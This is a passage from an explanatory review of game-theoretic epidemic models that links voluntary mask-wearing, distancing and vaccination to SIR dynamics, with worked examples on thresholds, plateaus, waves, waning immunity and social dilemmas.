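*The impact of threshold decision mechanisms of collective behavior on disease spread* (Morsky, Magpantay and colleagues, 2023) applies a norm of this kind to a voluntary measure that slows transmission. It uses a "tipping-point" rule from sociology, under which a person adopts a behaviour once enough others have, and the number required falls as the perceived risk of infection rises. In their 2022 preprint, Morsky and colleagues call the resulting resistance to change "stickiness". They find that the total number of infections is very sensitive to when people respond, and that a small error near the best timing can cause many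 more. The total can also rise and then fall as the disease becomes more contagious, as distancing becomes more burdensome or as the penalty for ignoring the norm grows.

In Morsky's vaccination model, the difference in payoff between vaccinating and not is βI − ρ − θ(1 − 2v), where ρ is the perceived burden of the vaccine and v is the average willingness to take it. With β = 0.4 a day and ρ and θ both 0.01, an unwilling population starts to want the vaccine at a prevalence of 5%, while a willing one stops wanting it only as prevalence approaches zero. Willingness moves towards 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), where d is the payoff difference. It can therefore recover from zero, which avoids the main weakness of imitation.

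Under a weak norm, people take up the vaccine quickly when an outbreak begins but stop having boosters soon after infections fall. Under a strong norm, they start late and then keep going. Morsky finds that, as a result, total infections over 400 days do not consistently rise or fall with θ. In simulations of 10,000 people on a network, infections are lower when people respond to their own contacts than when they respond to the whole population, because those with infected neighbours act first, where it helps most. In this model, a vaccination campaign is most useful at the start of an epidemic, when it can overcome the reluctance to go first.

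A vaccinated person in the model stays protected for 100 days on average, even if opinions change, whereas a mask stops working when its wearer takes it off. A norm that fades slowly may therefore matter more for masks. Morsky also took the values of θ and ρ from the earlier work on distancing, where they make opinions oscillate. The model therefore shows that norms can cause repeated swings in behaviour, but it does not estimate how strong norms are.

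### Fear and peer pressure on a network

Qiu, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the coevolution of mask wearing and epidemics*, model decisions with thresholds instead of payoffs. A person wears a mask on a given day if the share of their neighbours who wore one the day before exceeded their own peer-pressure threshold, if prevalence the day before exceeded their own fear threshold, or if they belong to the 1% who always wear one. Peer-pressure thresholds are spread evenly between 30% and 100%, and fear thresholds between 0.1% and 15%. The disease spreads through one network and mask wearing through another that connects the same 30,000 people.

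These values give a rough idea of how the two motives combine if everyone can see everyone else, so that the network does not matter. At 3% prevalence, about 19% of people wear a mask out of fear and another 1% always wear one, which is too few to persuade anyone else. At about 4.5%, the share of wearers reaches 30% and meets the lowest peer-pressure thresholds. If prevalence stays above that level, each group of new wearers persuades more people until everyone wears a mask. Adoption therefore rises gradually with prevalence and then jumps.

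In the simulations by Qiu and colleagues, this means that a more contagious disease can infect fewer people in total. For mildly contagious diseases, total infections rise with the transmission probability. Prevalence never gets high enough for peer pressure to sustain mask-wearing, so people take their masks off when fear subsides, and infections return. Above a threshold transmission probability, total infections drop abruptly because the first peak is high enough to make almost everyone wear a mask. In one example, only about 140 of the 30,000 people were without one, and peer pressure then kept the masks on until the disease died out. Total infections rise again for still more contagious diseases. If a mandate makes people who already wear masks keep them on once infections begin to fall, there is only one wave.

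The drop persists when Qiu and colleagues change the networks, the thresholds and the effectiveness of masks, and when they add habits or infections without symptoms. In a simplified version without a network, fear alone produces the drop, but peer pressure alone does not.

The model leaves out the drawbacks of wearing a mask, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if masks became more comfortable. It also has no upper prevalence threshold above which people take their masks off, because a person whose fear threshold is 5% is still afraid at 60%. In Glaubitz and Fu's game, higher prevalence can lead people to take their masks off.

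### Planning for the whole epidemic

People who copy a neighbour or follow a norm respond to present conditions. People may also consider how long the epidemic will last, how likely they are to catch the disease eventually, and whether a vaccine is on its way. Reluga models such people with a differential game, in which a strategy is a path of choices over time.

Investment in distancing lowers a person's risk of infection, with diminishing returns. Given a forecast of prevalence and a distancing plan, a person can calculate the probability of being susceptible, infected or recovered on any future day, and from these the plan's expected total cost. The best plan minimises that cost, and it is a Nash equilibrium if everyone following the plan would produce the forecast prevalence.

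The calculation is difficult because prevalence depends on what people have done since the start of the epidemic, while the value of staying healthy today depends on what will happen until the end. Reluga solves for both together on a computer by working backwards from possible endings.

Each decision depends on the future because a person who avoids infection today may still catch the disease later, so avoiding it today is worth less than the full cost of infection. In the running example without precautions, a person who avoids infection at the start has a 10.7% chance of never being infected, so with C_I = 10, doing so is worth about 1.07 units.

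This gain grows as the epidemic proceeds, because someone who is still healthy late on is more likely to stay healthy. This is why Reluga finds that, at a given level of infection, people invest most when the smallest share of the population is still susceptible. Glaubitz and Fu always use the full C_I in their payoffs.

### A formula for distancing with foresight

Models of this kind usually have no exact solution. Schnyder and colleagues found one in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, and Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics*, extend it to diseases whose spread depends on the behaviour of both the susceptible and the infected person. People choose a level of activity k, where 1 is normal life and 0 is complete isolation, and lose (1 − k)² per unit of time, so that halving one's activity costs a quarter as much as complete isolation.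 In equilibrium, if transmission is proportional to the activity of the susceptible person and unaffected by that of the infected person,

1 − k = ½ R₀ α s_f I

Here α is the cost of an infection divided by the cost of complete isolation for one infectious period, and s_f is the share of the population that never catches the disease. Both are constant during an epidemic, so the reduction in activity is exactly proportional to prevalence.

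The proportion is exact because S cancels. People in this model do not know whether they are susceptible, so they multiply the benefit of caution by the probability that they are, which is S. For a susceptible person, avoiding infection is worth the cost of infection multiplied by the probability of never being infected later, s_f/S. In models where people know their status and only the susceptible distance, S does not cancel and distancing is strongest after infections peak.

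In the running example with C_SD = 2, isolation for a quarter of a unit lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, so α is 20. Solving the equations gives s_f = 0.31, and people reduce their activity by about 7.75 percentage points for each percentage point of prevalence. Prevalence peaks at about 6%, when people have cut their activity by almost half, and 69% eventually catch the disease. Without precautions, prevalence peaks at 23.3% and 89.3% eventually catch the disease.

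Schnyder and colleagues also calculate how costly an infection has to be for people to change the epidemic noticeably. For R₀ = 2.5, their formulas give thresholds of about α = 5.1 for peak height and 6.8 for total infections. Distancing that costs 8.5 per window corresponds to α = 4.7, which is below both.

In the model, the exponent x measures how strongly a susceptible person's own behaviour affects transmission, and the exponent y measures the same for the infected person. If both equal a half, the formula contains an extra factor of one half, so people respond less to the same prevalence. If only the infected person's behaviour matters, nobody distances, because susceptible people gain nothing from it and infected people have already caught the disease.

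When x + y = 1 and R₀ is 4, the formula is certain to be an equilibrium at every infection cost only if x is at least two-thirds. For smaller x, a person could do better by departing from it if the cost of infection is high enough, and Schnyder and colleagues do not know what the equilibrium is then. People in the model must also know current prevalence precisely and foresee how the epidemic will end. Schnyder and colleagues suggest that testing sewage could provide the prevalence, but these requirements are very hard to meet at the beginning of an outbreak, when even R₀ is uncertain.

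### A proportional response without foresight

Foresight is not what makes distancing proportional to prevalence. Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021), in *Epidemics with Behavior*, a model that appears in later versions under the names Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos, assume a fixed cost of infection and people who consider only the present. A susceptible person chooses a level of distancing d between 0 and 1 and loses (c/2)d² from it, plus (1 − d)βI times the cost of infection. The best choice is

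d = βI C_I/c

up to a maximum of 1. In the running example, complete distancing costs 2 per window, so c = 4 and d = 25I. People reduce their contacts by a quarter at 1% prevalence, by half at 2% and completely at 4%. In Glaubitz and Fu's game nobody would distance at 2%, and everyone would eventually do so above 2.2%.

The corresponding figure with foresight was 7.75, which is 0.31 times the figure without it. This ratio equals s_f, the chance of never catching the disease, so in this pair of models looking ahead weakens distancing by exactly that factor.

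Fukuda and colleagues prove that their equilibrium is unique and that prevalence has at most one peak. People adjust at once and in proportion, so no delayed overreaction sets off another wave. They also show that a higher transmission rate can lower the peak. In the running example, at 2% prevalence and with nearly everyone susceptible, each infected person infects others at a rate of 10 × 0.5 = 5 per unit of time. If β were 15, people would cut their contacts by three-quarters and the rate would be 15 × 0.25 = 3.75.

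A measure that reduces transmission can raise the peak if it makes people feel safe enough to go out more, though it always reduces the number of people infected over the whole epidemic. Lowering the cost of distancing always lowers the peak. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that modellers should represent a mask mandate as a lower transmission rate and the closure of bars and restaurants as a lower cost of distancing, because the two can have opposite effects on the peak. They present the higher peak as a possibility, and cite work by Chernozhukov and colleagues showing that mask mandates reduced COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States.

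### Waiting for a vaccine

In Glaubitz and Fu's game, news that a vaccine will arrive in two months changes nobody's behaviour, because the payoffs depend on current prevalence, not future prevalence. Such news has no effect in the norm models either. But it can completely change what people choose if they plan ahead.

Without a vaccine, avoiding infection today often only postpones it, but a person who stays uninfected until a vaccine arrives avoids it for good. Reluga, and Schnyder and colleagues, assume that everyone still susceptible is vaccinated on a known day and is immune at once. Schnyder and colleagues solve their model only for a distant vaccine, but their derivation of the gain from avoiding infection also holds for an earlier one if s_f stands for the share of people still susceptible on the day it arrives. If that share is 80%, people in the running example cut their activity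 by 20 percentage points for each point of prevalence, compared with 7.75 when they expect the epidemic to run its course. More people then stay uninfected until the vaccine arrives, which makes caution more worthwhile.

Reluga also points out that nobody should isolate while waiting for a vaccine for so long that it costs more than the disease. In the running example, complete distancing at 2 units per window is worth sustaining for at most five windows, or five months if a window is a month. At 8.5 units per window, it is worth sustaining for at most about five weeks. Researchers have longer to produce a vaccine that still helps if distancing costs less or officials detect the epidemic earlier. If no vaccine or other intervention ever comes, Reluga finds that distancing never recovers more than 30% of the cost of infection, and that individuals benefit most when R₀ is around 2.

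### Where the sharp thresholds come from

Whether people adopt protection suddenly or gradually depends mostly on the shape of the cost function. In Glaubitz and Fu's model, anyone who uses a measure at all bears its full cost, so people use it only when the risk is large enough to justify that cost. With a quadratic cost, a very small reduction in contacts costs almost nothing, so people reduce their contacts at least slightly whenever there is any infection.

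Reluga's model falls between the two. The first unit of investment has a cost and lowers the risk by a limited amount, so people do nothing until the expected gain exceeds that cost, and then increase their effort gradually. If R₀ is too low, they never start. A model in which people look ahead can therefore still have a threshold, but the response beyond it is gradual.

Differences between people also blur thresholds. In Qiu and colleagues' model, each person has a sharp fear threshold, but the share of people who are afraid rises smoothly because the thresholds differ.

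Distancing and mask-wearing may need different kinds of cost in the game. A person can see two friends instead of ten, so a cost that rises smoothly is reasonable for distancing. Wearing a mask is closer to a yes-or-no choice, at least for a given journey, so a fixed cost suits it better. In a model with both kinds of cost, people would gradually see fewer friends but switch abruptly to masks.

Foresight would still affect when they put the masks on. Suppose a mask halves the transmission rate and costs 1 unit, and someone expects a 31% chance of escaping the disease for good. Avoiding infection is worth about 3.1 units to this person, so the mask costs 32% of the loss it might prevent. The limit for such a mask is 25%, so the person does not wear it at any prevalence. If a vaccine is certain to arrive at the end of the window, avoiding infection is worth the full 10 units, and the same person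 wears the mask from 2.4% prevalence.

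## Running the game through an epidemic

Payoffs depend on prevalence, and prevalence depends on how many susceptible people protect themselves. Joining the game to the SIR model takes one change, which is to replace β with the average transmission rate among people who are still susceptible:

b = βx_NSD + β_FC x_FC

People who keep their distance add nothing to b because they cannot catch the disease. The epidemic equations become

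dS/dt = −bSI

dI/dt = bSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

and the three equations for copying what pays, from the previous section, determine how x_SD, x_FC and x_NSD change. S, I and R add up to 1, and so do the three strategy shares, so four numbers describe the whole state at any moment. Infections grow while bS is greater than γ. In the running example γ is 4, and b is 10 when nobody takes precautions.

### One cycle

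In the running example, C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4. Wearing a mask is better than taking no measure when prevalence is above 1.9%. Distancing is better than taking no measure above 2.2%, and better than wearing a mask above 2.6%. At the start a few people use each measure, and their numbers are falling because the disease is rare.

If the unit of time is a month, prevalence passes all three thresholds within days. Masks and distancing then start to spread, but few people use them at first, so infections keep growing until bS has fallen to 4. If 80% of the population is still susceptible then, b has to be 5, which requires half of susceptible people to distance or five-sixths of them to wear masks.

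After the peak, infections fall, but protection keeps spreading while prevalence is above the thresholds. As prevalence drops, distancing starts to decline relative to masks at 2.6% and relative to no measure at 2.2%, and masks start to decline relative to no measure at 1.9%. Infections continue to fall for a while because many people are still cautious. Once enough of them have relaxed for bS to exceed 4 again, infections rise, but precautions keep declining until prevalence climbs back to the thresholds.

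Protection therefore lags behind prevalence. Few people are protected when prevalence reaches 3% on the way up, but most are when it returns to 3% on the way down. A delay is enough to make adoption rise and then fall over time, without an upper threshold like I4. Plotting adoption against prevalence over a whole wave will give a loop instead of a single curve.

### If everyone adjusted at once

Without the delay there are no waves, and prevalence stays at I*, the lower of I1 and I3, until herd immunity. Glaubitz and Fu solved this case for distancing alone in 2020 and extended the solution to masks in *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*.

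At a constant prevalence, new infections exactly replace recoveries, so the susceptible share falls at the steady rate γI*. It starts at 1 − I* if nobody has recovered yet, and the plateau ends when it reaches γ/β, because infections then fall without any precautions. The plateau lasts

(1 − γ/β − I*)/(γI*)

With I* = 1.9%, this is 0.581/0.0761, or about 7.6 units of time. This is slightly too long, because about 1.3% of people have already recovered by the time an epidemic that began with a handful of cases reaches 1.9% prevalence. Allowing for them gives 7.5.

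The share of susceptible people who wear a mask changes throughout the plateau. Keeping infections constant requires b = γ/S, which means that

x_FC = (β − γ/S)/(β − β_FC)

The share of susceptible people wearing masks starts at 99%, falls to 70% halfway through, when 69% of the population is still susceptible, and reaches zero at the end. Prevalence and the payoffs stay constant throughout. Mask-wearing declines because people who have recovered no longer pass the disease on, so fewer of the remaining susceptible people need protection to keep infections level. Someone who saw only the decline might attribute it to fatigue, which this model does not include.

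When the plateau ends, nobody has a reason to take precautions, and the rest of the epidemic follows the plain SIR equations from S = 0.4 and I = 0.019. The quantity S + I − 0.4 ln S stays constant from then on, so the final susceptible share solves

S − 0.4 ln S = 0.4 + 0.019 − 0.4 ln 0.4

The solution is S = 0.289, so about 71% of the population catches the disease, compared with 89% when nobody takes precautions and 60% at the herd immunity threshold. Glaubitz and Fu give the general formula for the final share infected as 1 + (γ/β)W(−exp(−1 − βI*/γ)), where W is the Lambert W function and W(x) is the number w that satisfies we^w = x.

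The formulas give these results for the running example:

| What sets the threshold | I* | Length of the plateau | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, β_FC = 1 | 1.2% | 12.4 | 69.0% |
| Mask, β_FC = 4 | 1.9% | 7.6 | 71.1% |
| Distancing, C_SD = 2 | 2.2% | 6.5 | 71.9% |
| Distancing, C_SD = 8.5 | 19.0% | 0.5 | 87.5% |

In the last row people begin to distance so late that the epidemic is nearly the same as one without precautions. When the threshold I* is low, changing it has a weaker effect on total infections than on how long people must be careful. Total infections exceed 60% by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of I*, while the plateau's length is roughly proportional to 1/I*. Cutting the threshold to a quarter of its value, from 1.9% to 0.48%, lowers the excess from 11 percentage points to 6 and lengthens the plateau from 7.6 to 31 units of time.

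### When masks cannot hold the level

The calculation assumes that people can keep prevalence at I*. Distancing can always do this, because b falls to zero if all susceptible people distance. At the start of the running example, only about 60% of them need to. Masks can lower b no further than β_FC, so they can keep prevalence at I* only while β_FC S is at most γ, a condition that the 2024 calculation omits. The mask with β_FC = 4 just meets this condition, since γ is also 4, so 99% of susceptible people have to wear one at first.

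With a slightly worse mask (β_FC = 4.5) and C_SD = 2, everyone puts on a mask when prevalence reaches I3 = 2.1%, but infections still grow because 96% of people are susceptible and 4.5 × 0.96 is more than 4. Prevalence climbs to I2 = 2.3%, where distancing becomes as good as a mask, and enough people switch to distancing to stop the rise. Once the susceptible share is below 89%, masks are sufficient by themselves and prevalence returns to 2.1%.

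If the cost of distancing is higher, prevalence may never reach the threshold for it. With C_SD = 8.5 and β_FC = 7, everyone wears a mask from 5.2% prevalence, and distancing becomes worthwhile only at 19.8%. The SIR equations with a transmission rate of 7 give a peak of 12.5%. By the time prevalence has fallen back to 5.2% and the masks come off, only 33% of the population is susceptible, so infections keep declining. There is a single wave and no plateau. In total, 78% of the population is infected, close to the 77% that the plateau formula would give, but the peak is more than twice as high as I*. When masks leave much of the transmission rate in place, the formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of total infections but a poor one of how many people are ill at once.

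### Waves around the threshold

Real people take time to react, so prevalence swings around I* instead of staying there. In the 2020 model, where people choose only between distancing and taking no measure, each swing is smaller than the last, until a peak no longer reaches I* and the epidemic dies out.

Successive waves shrink because people become immune. Let E be the share of susceptible people who distance. If S were fixed, dividing the equation for I by the equation for E would give a separable equation whose solutions are closed loops, so the epidemic would repeat the same wave forever. In a real epidemic, each wave leaves fewer people susceptible, so the next rise is slower and a smaller response is enough to end it.

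In one set of simulations, Glaubitz and Fu varied only the cost of distancing, keeping β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 per day and the cost of infection at 200. At these rates, herd immunity requires 37.5% of people to be immune, and about 65% would catch the disease without distancing. The thresholds below follow from the formula for I1, and the other figures are Glaubitz and Fu's.

| C_SD | I* | Day of herd immunity | Prevalence on that day | Share ever infected |
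|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.13% | 70 | 0.45% | 44.18% |
| 1.6 | 1.00% | 90 | 0.35% | 43.89% |
| 1.4 | 0.88% | 105 | 0.42% | 44.42% |

With a distancing cost of 1.8, there are two waves. At 1.6 both are smaller and fewer people are infected in total, though a third wave is just starting. At 1.4 that third wave is under way when the population reaches herd immunity, and more people are infected in total than at 1.8, even though distancing costs less. The overshoot beyond herd immunity depends on how many people are infectious on the day the population reaches it. Lowering the threshold makes the waves smaller but can also add one, which can raise the total if it is under way on that day.

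The three totals in the table differ by at most half a percentage point, and all are about 21 points below the total without distancing. Over a wider range of costs, Glaubitz and Fu find that total infections rise with the cost of distancing, with small fluctuations around that trend. A modeller who compares two policies should check that the difference between them is not one of these fluctuations.

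The speed of adjustment has similar effects. With β = 0.9, γ = 0.6 and a cost of infection 100 times that of distancing, raising the responsiveness ω from 5 to 7 increased the share ever infected from 43.2% to 44.3%, because a fourth wave developed. At ω = 8 that wave was already receding when the population reached herd immunity, and the total was 44.0%. As ω increases further, the oscillations shrink and the total approaches the value for instant adjustment, which is 44.8% according to the formula.

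In these simulations, people who adjust slowly do slightly better than people who adjust instantly. With instant adjustment, prevalence at herd immunity is exactly I*. With delayed adjustment it is usually lower, because a little distancing is enough to make infections fall near the end of the epidemic, and people who relax late keep them falling. For the first row of the cost table, the total is 44.2% with delayed adjustment and would be 48.6% with instant adjustment.

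Delay can be harmful under other conditions. Both sets of simulations begin with 15 to 20% of susceptible people already distancing and a reproduction number of 1.5 or 1.6, so the response has time to catch up. *Effect of time-varying adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions* (N'konzi, Chukwu and Nyabadza, 2022) simulates a disease with a reproduction number of nearly 9. Its population also adjusts by imitation, and adherence to official rules grows when prevalence is above a tolerance level. With a tolerance of 1%, prevalence still peaked above 20%. Stricter rules barely lowered the peak, and very strict ones produced several waves. Lower tolerance worked much better. With strict rules, the peak fell from 31.1% at a tolerance of 2% to 1.4% at a tolerance of about 0.02%.

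Later waves need not be smaller than earlier ones either. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) let the payoff from distancing depend on how many others distance as well as on prevalence. If a lone distancer gains nothing even when the disease is common, there is one large peak. If a lone distancer gains but distancing is no longer worthwhile once everyone does it, the waves shrink. If distancing is worthwhile at high prevalence whatever others do, the waves can either shrink or grow at first. In the paper's examples, they grow when the benefit of distancing at high prevalence increases with the number of people doing it. People then reinforce one another both when they start distancing and when they stop, so they overshoot further each time. In Glaubitz and Fu's game, the payoffs don't depend on what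 others are doing, and the waves shrink only because the number of susceptible people falls.

### From distancing to masks

With three strategies, the mix of measures changes from wave to wave. In the 2024 preprint's simulations, people who keep their distance at first later switch to masks, and the population does not switch back.

The switching equations explain the direction. Let A, B and D be the payoff advantages from the previous section: distancing over a mask, distancing over no measure, and a mask over no measure. The ratio of distancers to mask wearers then changes according to

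d/dt ln(x_SD/x_FC) = ω[(x_SD + x_FC) tanh(κA/2) + x_NSD(tanh(κB/2) − tanh(κD/2))]

Since B − D equals A, both terms in the brackets have the same sign as A. Distancers therefore gain on mask wearers whenever prevalence is above I2, and lose ground to them whenever it is below. (Infection slightly favours distancers, because mask wearers leave the susceptible group and distancers do not.)

With C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4, distancing does better than masks only when prevalence is above I2 = 2.6%. Almost everyone is unprotected when the first wave begins, so prevalence rises far above 2.6% and distancing spreads. Later waves are smaller and spend less time above 2.6%, and masks do better in the troughs between them. Once the peaks stay below 2.6%, masks do better than distancing until the epidemic ends. The shift to masks is one-way because the waves shrink. The payoffs don't include fatigue with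 distancing or a growing preference for masks.

Anything that makes a later wave large can therefore reverse it. Glaubitz and Fu mention that their model leaves out new strains and seasonality, among other things. Suppose prevalence is on the 1.9% plateau and a variant raises both transmission rates by 40%. All the thresholds fall by a factor of 1.4, and I2 drops to just below 1.9%, so distancing is now better than a mask at the current prevalence. If more than 71% of people are still susceptible, masks can no longer hold infections down, and some people have to return to distancing. This assumes they notice the change immediately.

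A variant that escapes immunity would have a stronger effect. Late in the plateau, when 45% of the population is susceptible, about 19% of susceptible people wear masks. If the variant raised the susceptible share to 90%, prevalence would double about every five days and pass 2.6% within three days, before many people could react. Distancing would be worthwhile again, but it might return slowly because people adopt it by copying distancers, and few would be left. This may partly explain the model's one-way shift.

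Seasons can also bring back large waves. *Seasonal social dilemmas* (Flores, de Azevedo-Lopes and colleagues, 2024) studies a conflict between individual and group interests that changes over the year. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *The Seasonal Challenge of Disease Prevention*, people in such a model drop precautions as cases decline, which sets up the next wave in winter, when the disease spreads more easily. Adherence then follows a yearly cycle. With three strategies, a winter peak above I2 would favour distancing each year, and summer would favour masks or no precautions.

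### When immunity wears off

The SIR model assumes that recovered people are immune for good. Suppose instead that they lose their immunity at rate δ, so that it lasts 1/δ on average. On the plateau, the susceptible share then falls by γI* per unit of time through infection and rises by δR through lost immunity. The plateau can end only if the susceptible share is still falling when it gets to γ/β, where R = 1 − γ/β − I*. That requires

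1/δ > (1 − γ/β − I*)/(γI*)

The right side is how long the plateau would last if immunity were permanent. If immunity lasts for less time than that, the population never reaches herd immunity and the plateau continues indefinitely. In the running example, the limit is 7.6 units of time. If the unit is a month and immunity lasts three months, prevalence stays at 1.9%, the susceptible share settles at 75%, and 78% of susceptible people wear a mask at any given time.

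Births can have the same effect by supplying new susceptible people. In the model of N'konzi and colleagues, where recovery brings lasting immunity, one of the long-run states has prevalence exactly at the public's tolerance level.

These are steady states, and a population that adjusts slowly may not settle into one. *Synchronized disease and behavioural dynamics in weakly coupled populations* (Wang, Park and Morsky, 2026) combines immunity that lasts 100 days with voluntary vaccination and a norm that favours doing what others do. With parameters chosen to resemble COVID-19, infections and the willingness to vaccinate rise and fall in a cycle that never shrinks. The cycle occurs only if people are fairly sensitive to differences in payoff. In a middle range of sensitivity, both the cycle and a steady level of infection are stable, and the starting point determines which one the population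 reaches.

Wang and colleagues also link two such populations weakly. The populations' waves end up in step if a few infections cross between them, but can end up either in step or exactly opposed if only social pressure crosses. The protective measure in their model is a vaccine, so the result does not carry over directly to masks. It still removes the main support for a one-way shift, because waves that keep their height can exceed I2 every time.

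Infections can settle to a steady level instead of recurring in endless waves, even when immunity wanes. In *Dynamics in a behavioral–epidemiological model for individual adherence to a nonpharmaceutical intervention*, Saad-Roy and Traulsen (2023) let people choose whether to follow one measure while immunity wears off. They prove in the supplementary material that the steady state in which some people follow the measure and others do not is stable, so small disturbances die away. In their model, each person who follows the measure immediately lowers everyone else's risk, so the benefit of joining shrinks as others join, which limits overshooting.

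### Behaviour that cancels a change in transmission

The same model has a surprising long-run property. The measure reduces the transmission rate to pβ, and it works equally well whether the susceptible or the infected person uses it. Let x be the share of the population that follows it, c its cost per week and ξ the perceived harm of an infection. A person who ignores the measure becomes infected at the rate β(1 − (1 − p)x)I, because some contacts are with people who follow it. Following the measure removes a fraction 1 − p of that rate. The two choices pay the same when

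β(1 − (1 − p)x)I = c/((1 − p)ξ)

The right side does not contain β. With p = 0.5, ξ = 10 and c = 1, it is 0.2, so a person who ignores the measure becomes infected at a rate of 0.2 per week however contagious the disease is. If β rises, more people follow the measure until the rate is back at 0.2. This rate and the durations of illness and immunity determine how many people are infected in the long run, so that number does not depend on β either.

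Saad-Roy and Traulsen use a recovery rate of 1 per week and immunity that lasts three months on average. With the values above, their formulas give a constant infected share of 5.3% for every β between about 3.8 and 7.6 per week. As β increases over that range, the share of people who follow the measure rises from zero to 100%. Nobody follows the measure below that range and everybody does above it, and in both cases a more contagious disease infects more people.

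The cancellation also occurs when transmission falls. If a government closes venues and β falls from 7 to 5, the infected share remains 5.3% in the long run because fewer people follow the voluntary measure. Saad-Roy and Traulsen conclude that a government imposing such a rule should also lower the cost of the voluntary measure, for example by providing free masks. Vaccination does reduce infections in their model, since it removes susceptible people without changing the balance of payoffs. If 5% of susceptible people were vaccinated each week, the infected share would fall to 4.5%, and at β = 6 the share of people following the measure would fall from 74% to 52%.

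A more contagious disease can leave infections unchanged or reduce them, depending on whom the measure protects. In Glaubitz and Fu's game a mask protects only its wearer, so an unmasked person's risk depends on βI, however many others wear one. The threshold I3 is then inversely proportional to the transmission rates, and with waning immunity a more contagious disease would settle at a lower prevalence if masks could still hold it there. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that prevalence fell in this way for a disease without immunity. When masks protect both the wearer and others, the extra mask wearers also lower the risk of people without masks, which removes the incentive that would have pushed prevalence lower.

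These results describe the long run and assume that costs and perceived harm never change. During an outbreak, a lower β still slows the spread and delays infections. Saad-Roy and Traulsen also assume that people's choices do not depend on whether they have recently been ill, an assumption that matters more when most people have some immunity.

### Why the best measures do not have the most users

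In the long run, a more effective measure can attract fewer people, because a small number of users lowers the risk of infection enough that others see no reason to adopt it. A measure that hardly works attracts nobody, so uptake is highest at intermediate effectiveness.

In the running example, holding infections steady at the start of the plateau requires 99% of susceptible people to wear a mask if β_FC = 4, but only 66% if β_FC = 1. For the long-run model, Saad-Roy and Traulsen derive how effective a measure must be to attract the most people. With the values above and β = 5, that measure removes 70% of the transmission rate and 57% of the population follows it, compared with 52% for a perfect measure and 49% for one that removes half. For more contagious diseases, the highest share can reach 100%.

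Saad-Roy and Traulsen treat infection as equally common among people who follow the measure and people who do not, although the first group is better protected. Liu, Sieber and colleagues drop this simplification by tracking susceptible, infected and recovered people separately in each group, and still find that adherence peaks at intermediate effectiveness. They also derive when a measure attracts its first followers in a population where nobody uses it. With β = 10, infection five times as bad as a week of the measure, and immunity that lasts three months, the measure must reduce the transmission rate by at least 31%.

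At intermediate effectiveness, most of the infected people in this model follow the measure, because far more people follow it than do not. Each follower is still less likely to be infected than a non-follower, so the high share of followers among the infected is not evidence that the measure does harm.

The paper is less clear about how contagiousness affects infections. Its abstract links higher transmission rates to more adherence and fewer infections when measures are effective. In its results, however, the infection burden rises with the transmission rate, even when measures are moderately effective. Both could hold in different ranges of effectiveness, but the paper does not identify those ranges, so it does not settle whether behaviour more than offsets a rise in transmission.

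Liu, Sieber and colleagues also slowed behavioural change by a factor of 50 and found almost no effect on the long-run number of infections. The speed of adjustment determines the number and timing of waves in a single epidemic, but when a disease stays endemic for many years, it mostly affects how long the population takes to settle.

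## Comparing voluntary adoption with what is best for everyone

A person deciding whether to wear a mask weighs its drawbacks against their own risk of infection. The mask may also protect people they would otherwise have infected, but they don't take that benefit into account. A protective measure can therefore benefit the population overall even when it leaves the person who adopts it worse off.

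In the SIR model, people who consider only themselves ignore about a quarter of the benefit of their caution when R₀ is 2.5 and more than 60% when it is 1.5. Suppose that one person in the running example, where R₀ = 2.5, avoids all risk for the whole epidemic while everyone else behaves as usual. Without protection, that person would have had an 89% chance of infection. Everyone else's risk also falls very slightly because that person cannot pass the disease on, which prevents another 0.33 infections in total. When R₀ is 1.5, the person would have had a 58% chance of infection, and their caution prevents 0.97 infections among others. The ignored share is smaller for the more contagious disease because most of the people whom the cautious person would have infected catch it from somebody else anyway.

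### A game between two people

Traulsen and colleagues study the conflict in a game between two people who meet. Each either follows a measure (A, for adopt) or does not (N), and each person's payoff depends on both choices. Following the measure costs c. The risk Λ is the probability that the other person is infectious multiplied by the cost of an infection. Each α measures how easily the disease passes in one kind of meeting. Its first letter is the person's own choice and its second is the other person's.

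| Own choice | Payoff if the other does not adopt | Payoff if the other adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopt | −α_NN Λ | −α_NA Λ |
| Adopt | −α_AN Λ − c | −α_AA Λ − c |

The main illustration uses α_NN = 3.0, α_AN = 2.5, α_NA = 1.1 and α_AA = 1.0. If only one person adopts the measure, their own risk falls by 0.5Λ and the other person's by 1.9Λ, so most of the benefit goes to the other person. If the other person has already adopted it, adopting it too lowers one's own risk by only 0.1Λ. If both adopt it together, each person's risk falls by 2.0Λ. The three reductions in one's own risk, 0.1Λ, 0.5Λ and 2.0Λ, are the borders between four regimes.

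| Cost of the measure divided by risk (c/Λ) | What people choose | Better for everyone: all or none |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | all adopt | all |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | some adopt | all |
| 0.5 to 2.0 | none adopt | all |
| above 2.0 | none adopt | none |

When c/Λ is between 0.1 and 0.5, a person does better by adopting if few others do, and by not adopting if most others do. This is a snowdrift game. In a large population, adoption settles at a share of (0.5 − c/Λ)/0.4, which is half the population when c/Λ is 0.3. When c/Λ is between 0.5 and 2.0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by not adopting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both adopted than if neither did.

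Individual choice conflicts with what is best for everyone only at intermediate risk. When the risk is high, the wearer's own benefit is enough to justify the measure, and when it is low, even the combined benefit is too small. In between, the burden of the measure is greater than the private benefit but smaller than the total benefit. If following the measure for one meeting is 1% as bad as an infection, everyone adopts it when prevalence is above 10%, some people do between 2% and 10%, and nobody does below 2%, although universal adoption would be better down to 0.5%. The loss from leaving the choice to individuals is greatest at 2% prevalence, where each person loses 3.0Λ but would lose only 1.5Λ if everyone adopted.

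The border at c/Λ = 2.0 comes from comparing universal adoption with none. Partial adoption can be better than either, because the first adopters do more good than the last. Averaging the payoffs over a population shows that losses are lowest with universal adoption up to c/Λ = 1.6, with partial adoption between 1.6 and 2.4, and with no adoption above 2.4. At 2.0, losses are lowest when half the population adopts protection.

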